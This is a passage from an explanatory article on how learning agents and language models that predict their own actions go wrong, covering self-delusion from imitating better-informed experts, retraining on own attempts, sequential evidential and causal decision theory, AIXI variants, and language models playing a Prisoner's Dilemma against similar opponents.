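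| Market with limited bets and an enforcer | Yes, with exploration (argued) | Yes, except when exploring (argued) | Yes, since it uses conditional bets (proved) | Unknown |

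## Do learning agents that predict their own actions face the same problem?

A language model learns to predict text, and it acts by writing the text it predicts. The same model gives probabilities for its own words and for the replies it receives. An agent built on such a model works out what an action would lead to by adding the action to the record of events so far and predicting what comes next, which gives a conditional expectation.

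Adding the action can also change the model's beliefs about things the action couldn't have affected. Drivers usually brake because they have seen something in the road, so a model of drivers takes braking as a sign of a hazard. This works well for predicting other drivers. But if the model is doing the driving and brakes for no particular reason, it may infer a hazard that nobody saw.

### Copying an expert who knows more

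Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, reduce the problem to a choice between two boxes. One holds a prize worth +1 and the other a frog worth −1, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. We train a model on recordings of the expert, which show the box she opened and what was inside, but not what she knew. The model correctly learns that she opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

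Now the model has to open a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it copies the expert's frequencies and picks one at random, say box 1. Let θ be the box with the prize. If the model conditions on its own pick, Bayes' theorem gives

P(θ=1 | A=1) = P(A=1 | θ=1) · P(θ=1) / P(A=1) = (1 × ½) / ½ = 1.

The model is now certain that the prize is in box 1, and it would have been equally certain about box 2 if it had picked that. Treating the pick as an intervention cuts the link from the prize's location to the pick, so the probability stays where it was:

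P(θ=1 | do(A=1)) = P(θ=1) = ½.

The conditional expectation for opening box 1 is therefore +1, and the counterfactual expectation is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. An agent that used the conditional expectation would pay almost 1 to open a box that is worth nothing on average.

Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The mistake is to apply probabilities that are correct for the expert to somebody who doesn't know what the expert knows. This isn't really a fault in EDT. An EDT agent that knew it had picked at random would also give the prize a 50% chance of being in box 1, because a random pick is no evidence of where the prize is.

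To correct the mistake by intervening, the agent has to know what causes what. Suppose somebody always puts the prize in whichever box the player has chosen. The recordings would look the same, but the pick would determine where the prize is, and P(θ=1 | do(A=1)) would be 1.

### Taking a loss as good news

Self-delusion can get worse when the agent acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. The agent has a correct model of the machine and the expert but doesn't know which arm is best.

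Suppose the agent pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on a bad arm as on the best one, so it should count against arm 3. But if the agent conditions on its own pull, it also counts the pull as evidence for arm 3, because the expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best arm. Together, the pull and the loss multiply the odds of arm 3 over each other arm by 6 × ⅓ = 2, so the agent's probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%. If the agent treats the pull as an intervention, it counts only the loss, and the probability falls to about 8%.

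In one of three simulated runs, an agent that conditioned on its pulls chose the same bad arm 19 times out of 20 and won five times. In the other two runs, one such agent also settled on a bad arm, and the other settled on the best arm by chance. All three agents that treated their pulls as interventions ended up mostly pulling the best arm. Three short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains why the first agent kept choosing a bad arm.

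Language models learn from text by people who often knew things that the text doesn't reveal. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, saying the menu has tacos, but the chatbot goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again. In the training text, a confident statement about a menu usually came from someone who had read it, so the chatbot treats its own earlier guess as good evidence of what the menu contains. The effect should be small when the rest of the conversation makes the hidden fact clear.

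One proposed method trains a learner to treat its own actions as interventions. The learner predicts the expert's next action and then acts. The expert, who can see facts hidden from the learner, shows what she would have done instead, and the learner's prediction is scored against her answer. Since the learner's own actions carry no information about the hidden facts, it learns not to treat them as evidence about those facts.

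This requires an expert who is present during training. Recordings aren't enough, however many are collected, because once the learner acts differently from the recorded expert, the recording no longer shows what would happen next.

### Retraining on the agent's own attempts

A learner doesn't need the expert if it can see the results of its own actions. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct settings in every game, so the model can learn them, but the correct settings of the other five change from game to game. The experts know these settings and never flip a switch wrongly, so the model learns to expect success after a set of flips, even when some of the flips are its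 own guesses.

They then retrained the model on its own games, including the failures. The gap between its predictions of success and the truth, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so retraining mostly taught the model to recognise when it had failed.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a second error, in which the model mispredicts its own later actions. In their three-card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best plan is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and starting with a diamond but playing a heart later always loses.

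Suppose we train a model on players who choose at random and then ask it for the moves of a winner. A random player who starts with a diamond wins only a quarter of the time, because the next two cards are usually wrong. Most winners therefore started with a heart:

P(diamond first | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓.

The model starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, although it would have won by starting with a diamond. Every winner in its training data that starts with a diamond plays two more, so the model would have done the same. It avoids the diamond because it chooses its first move as if its later moves would be as bad as a random player's. Demski's chess player makes the same mistake by rejecting a winning queen sacrifice because poor players would get the follow-up wrong.

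Retraining on the model's own games corrects this. If the model plays a diamond first with probability p, it wins all of those games and half of the others, so the next version plays a diamond first with probability 2p/(1 + p). The probability rises from ⅓ to ½, ⅔ and ⅘, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that in games of fixed length that are either won or lost, repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy if the initial model gives every action a nonzero probability. Without that condition, an agent might never play a diamond first, and so never learn that it could win that way.

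Two rounds of retraining raised a model's average score at noughts and crosses from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first against a random opponent. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

Douglas and colleagues left tests on full-scale language models for later work. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a related experiment. The researchers interrupted a model's written reasoning about a move on a grid and added a sentence in the model's own voice, claiming that another look at the grid showed its second choice to be the correct move. In 201 cases, this was not the move the model made without the added sentence. In those cases, the sentence always switched the model to its second choice if the move it made otherwise had a probability below 70% at the time of the interruption, and still did so 62.5% of the time if that probability was 95% or more.

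Comparisons with neutral sentences suggest that the claim itself caused most of the effect. The model apparently treated a statement in its own reasoning as evidence about the grid, without observing the grid again. But the researchers wrote that statement, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model relies on its own guesses. Relying on its earlier reasoning is also usually sensible for a model.

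### EDT and CDT over many steps

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define both theories for an agent that alternates between acting and observing. Its model μ covers its own actions, its observations and a hidden state that may influence both. Let h be the history so far, a the next action and e the observation that follows. The value of taking a is

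V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)],

where the sum runs over the possible observations, u(e) is the utility of an observation, and the last term is the value of carrying on with the agent's plan. This is the action-evidential version of sequential EDT. The policy-evidential version conditions on the whole plan π as well as the next action, so it uses μ(e | h, a, π). Sequential CDT uses μ(e | h, do(a)). It has no separate version for plans, because a planned intervention is no evidence about anything.

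The two evidential versions differ when an agent can learn from its own plans. Suppose a parasite makes people want to stroke cats. The agent may later meet a kitten, and it can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. A policy-evidential agent plans not to stroke the kitten, takes this plan as a sign that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent doesn't count the plan as evidence, so it sees the doctor.

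Everitt and colleagues also give two new versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In the other, it can look inside the opaque box before choosing.

| | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitten and doctor | Sees the doctor, doesn't stroke | Skips the doctor, doesn't stroke | Sees the doctor, strokes |
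| Contract | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Signs, takes one box |
| Looking first | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't care about looking, takes both |

The evidential agents avoid looking because they would take both boxes once they knew what was inside.

These definitions require the model to give every action a positive probability, even though the agent's policy is deterministic, because otherwise some conditional expectations would again be undefined. The causal values also depend on what the modeller counts as part of the hidden state. The modeller can move all the uncertainty from the hidden state into chance without changing the probability of any action or observation, and sequential CDT then selects the same actions as action-evidential EDT. So a perfect record of actions and observations isn't enough to determine the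 causal values.

Sequential CDT doesn't fully prevent self-delusion either. It intervenes on the next action, but past actions still count as evidence about the hidden state. On the slot machine, a sequential CDT agent with a model of the expert would still treat its last pull as evidence that the machine is good, even though that pull lost. Ortega and colleagues avoid this by treating all the agent's past actions as interventions. Everitt and colleagues assume that the model describes the agent correctly, in which case the agent's past actions really are evidence.

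### An ideal agent that predicts itself

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. Roughly, it considers every environment that a program could produce and gives more weight to simpler ones. It updates on what it observes and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It treats its own actions as coming from outside the world, so it doesn't try to predict them.

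In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant of AIXI called joint AIXI, which predicts actions and observations as a single sequence. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted that action, so it follows a form of action-evidential decision theory.

Suppose each action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. A person would notice this rule within a few rounds, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never learns it for good. However long the sequence continues, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct reward keeps dropping below some fixed level less than 1. No program can generate this sequence, so the result assumes that an adversary chooses the actions.

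The failure depends on joint AIXI's probabilities adding up to less than 1, which can happen because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. If we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is still open.

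They assume an adversary because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its own hypotheses, so it can't have a fully accurate hypothesis about itself. In practice, joint AIXI's own policy would choose the actions, and it might never produce the bad sequence. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in ordinary environments.

Even the positive result covers only the actions the agent takes. An agent that always chose 0 would learn to expect a reward of 0 after choosing 0. But the theorem doesn't rule out that the agent would also expect 0 after choosing 1, in which case it would have no reason to try 1. An agent can keep taking the $5 in the five-and-ten problem for the same reason.

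Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. Its actions change only its beliefs about its own policy, and its observations change only its beliefs about the environment, so it can't mistake its own choice for evidence about a prize. It chooses each action assuming that it will then behave as it predicts. It comes to act like AIXI under certain assumptions, one of which is that its actual policy is among the policies it considers. Later work showed how to guarantee that this assumption holds by using reflective oracles.

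### Conditional expectations by choice

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) deliberately use conditional expectations. Each hypothesis in their theory is a "universe" that describes the agent together with its surroundings. The agent predicts what follows each action using ρ(e | h, a), where ρ is its weighted average of these hypotheses. An embedded best response is the policy with the highest expected reward under these predictions.

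They considered using interventions but chose conditional expectations for two reasons. Conditional expectations allow forms of cooperation that causal ones rule out, and they are closer to what current AI models estimate, since models that predict text or video give conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions.

An embedded best response is well defined only if the agent gives every action a nonzero probability after every history. Meulemans and colleagues call this a grain of uncertainty, and the agent has it if it gives some probability to a universe in which everything happens at random. They also require a grain of truth, meaning that the agent gives some probability to the actual universe, including its own behaviour in it. The agent's predictions then become accurate.

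A grain of truth also helps with self-delusion. In the two-box example, suppose the agent gives equal weight to the hypotheses that whoever picks the box knows where the prize is and that they are guessing. Before its first pick, the agent gives itself a 75% chance of finding the prize. Once it finds a frog, it can rule out the hypothesis that the picker knows, and the chance falls to 50%. Its conditional and counterfactual expectations then agree.

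Cooperation depends on correlations that remain after the agent has learned about itself. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against a proven exact copy, the agent compares a payoff of 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, as in logical decision theory, and cooperates. If its beliefs about its own policy and its surroundings were independent, it would defect like an ordinary agent. Meulemans and colleagues argue that independence is a poor assumption. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses will expect some similarity.

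They prove that agents with both grains approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs. Copies can cooperate in such an equilibrium, which they can't do in a standard Nash equilibrium of this game. But cooperation isn't guaranteed, because if both copies always defect and each believes that cooperating would bring it nothing, neither ever tests that belief.

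Their second reason, that predictive models don't easily allow interventions, doesn't mean that such models lack causal knowledge. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about an agent that keeps choosing nearly optimally when someone interferes with parts of its environment. One can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the points at which such an agent changes its choice. The theorem assumes that the agent's action doesn't affect the other variables that determine its utility, so it doesn't show that the agent could tell its own guess from an expert's informed choice.

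### What language models make of a similar opponent

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in 70% of its answers, and never at 100%.

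The models' written reasoning suggests that they disagree about what their own choice reveals about the other player's. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as CDT does. Others treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as they did. To calculate an expected payoff, these models also had to assume what a dissimilar player would do. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating has the higher expected payoff above 50% similarity if a dissimilar player always defects, but only above 75% if that player always makes the opposite choice. Kundu and colleagues found examples of both assumptions, though the first was more common.

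Most of the cooperation seems to have been self-interested, since the models nearly always mentioned their own payoff and seldom the total for both players. However, some models also cooperated when told that a score existed but wasn't available, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were only random noise. Cooperating because of a meaningless score is a statistical mistake under any decision theory. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tend to have attitudes more favourable to EDT.

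### Statistical errors and Löbian errors

In both the three-card game and Troll Bridge, the agent avoids a good action because it expects that anyone who takes it will do badly. In the card game, this belief comes from data about other players and is wrong about the agent. A few games in which the agent starts with a diamond begin to correct it. The agent in Troll Bridge instead derives the belief from its own code, and once it finds the proof, it holds the belief even after a long record of safe crossings.

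Self-delusion occurs only if a hidden fact influenced the people in the training data, and it can occur even in a model that can't do logical reasoning. A Löbian error can occur without any data, but only in an agent that can reason about its own proofs and act on the results. Retraining or a correct causal graph can fix self-delusion, but nobody has a satisfactory way to fix a Löbian error by intervening on a logical fact.

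*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a problem that partly resembles both. If a model treats the text it is predicting as its own output, almost any prediction is correct, because it outputs whatever it predicts. The usual way of generating text makes a model more likely to do so, because it feeds the model's words back to it as input. The prediction comes true because the model makes it, as with the sentences in the Löbian proofs. But the model could equally well have predicted something else, whereas Löb's theorem yields a proof of one particular sentence.

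No model in these experiments was given its own code or asked to prove what it would do, so the results don't show whether a language model would refuse to cross the bridge. If capable learners come to reason logically, as Demski expects, they might fix their statistical errors through experience and still find the Löbian proof.
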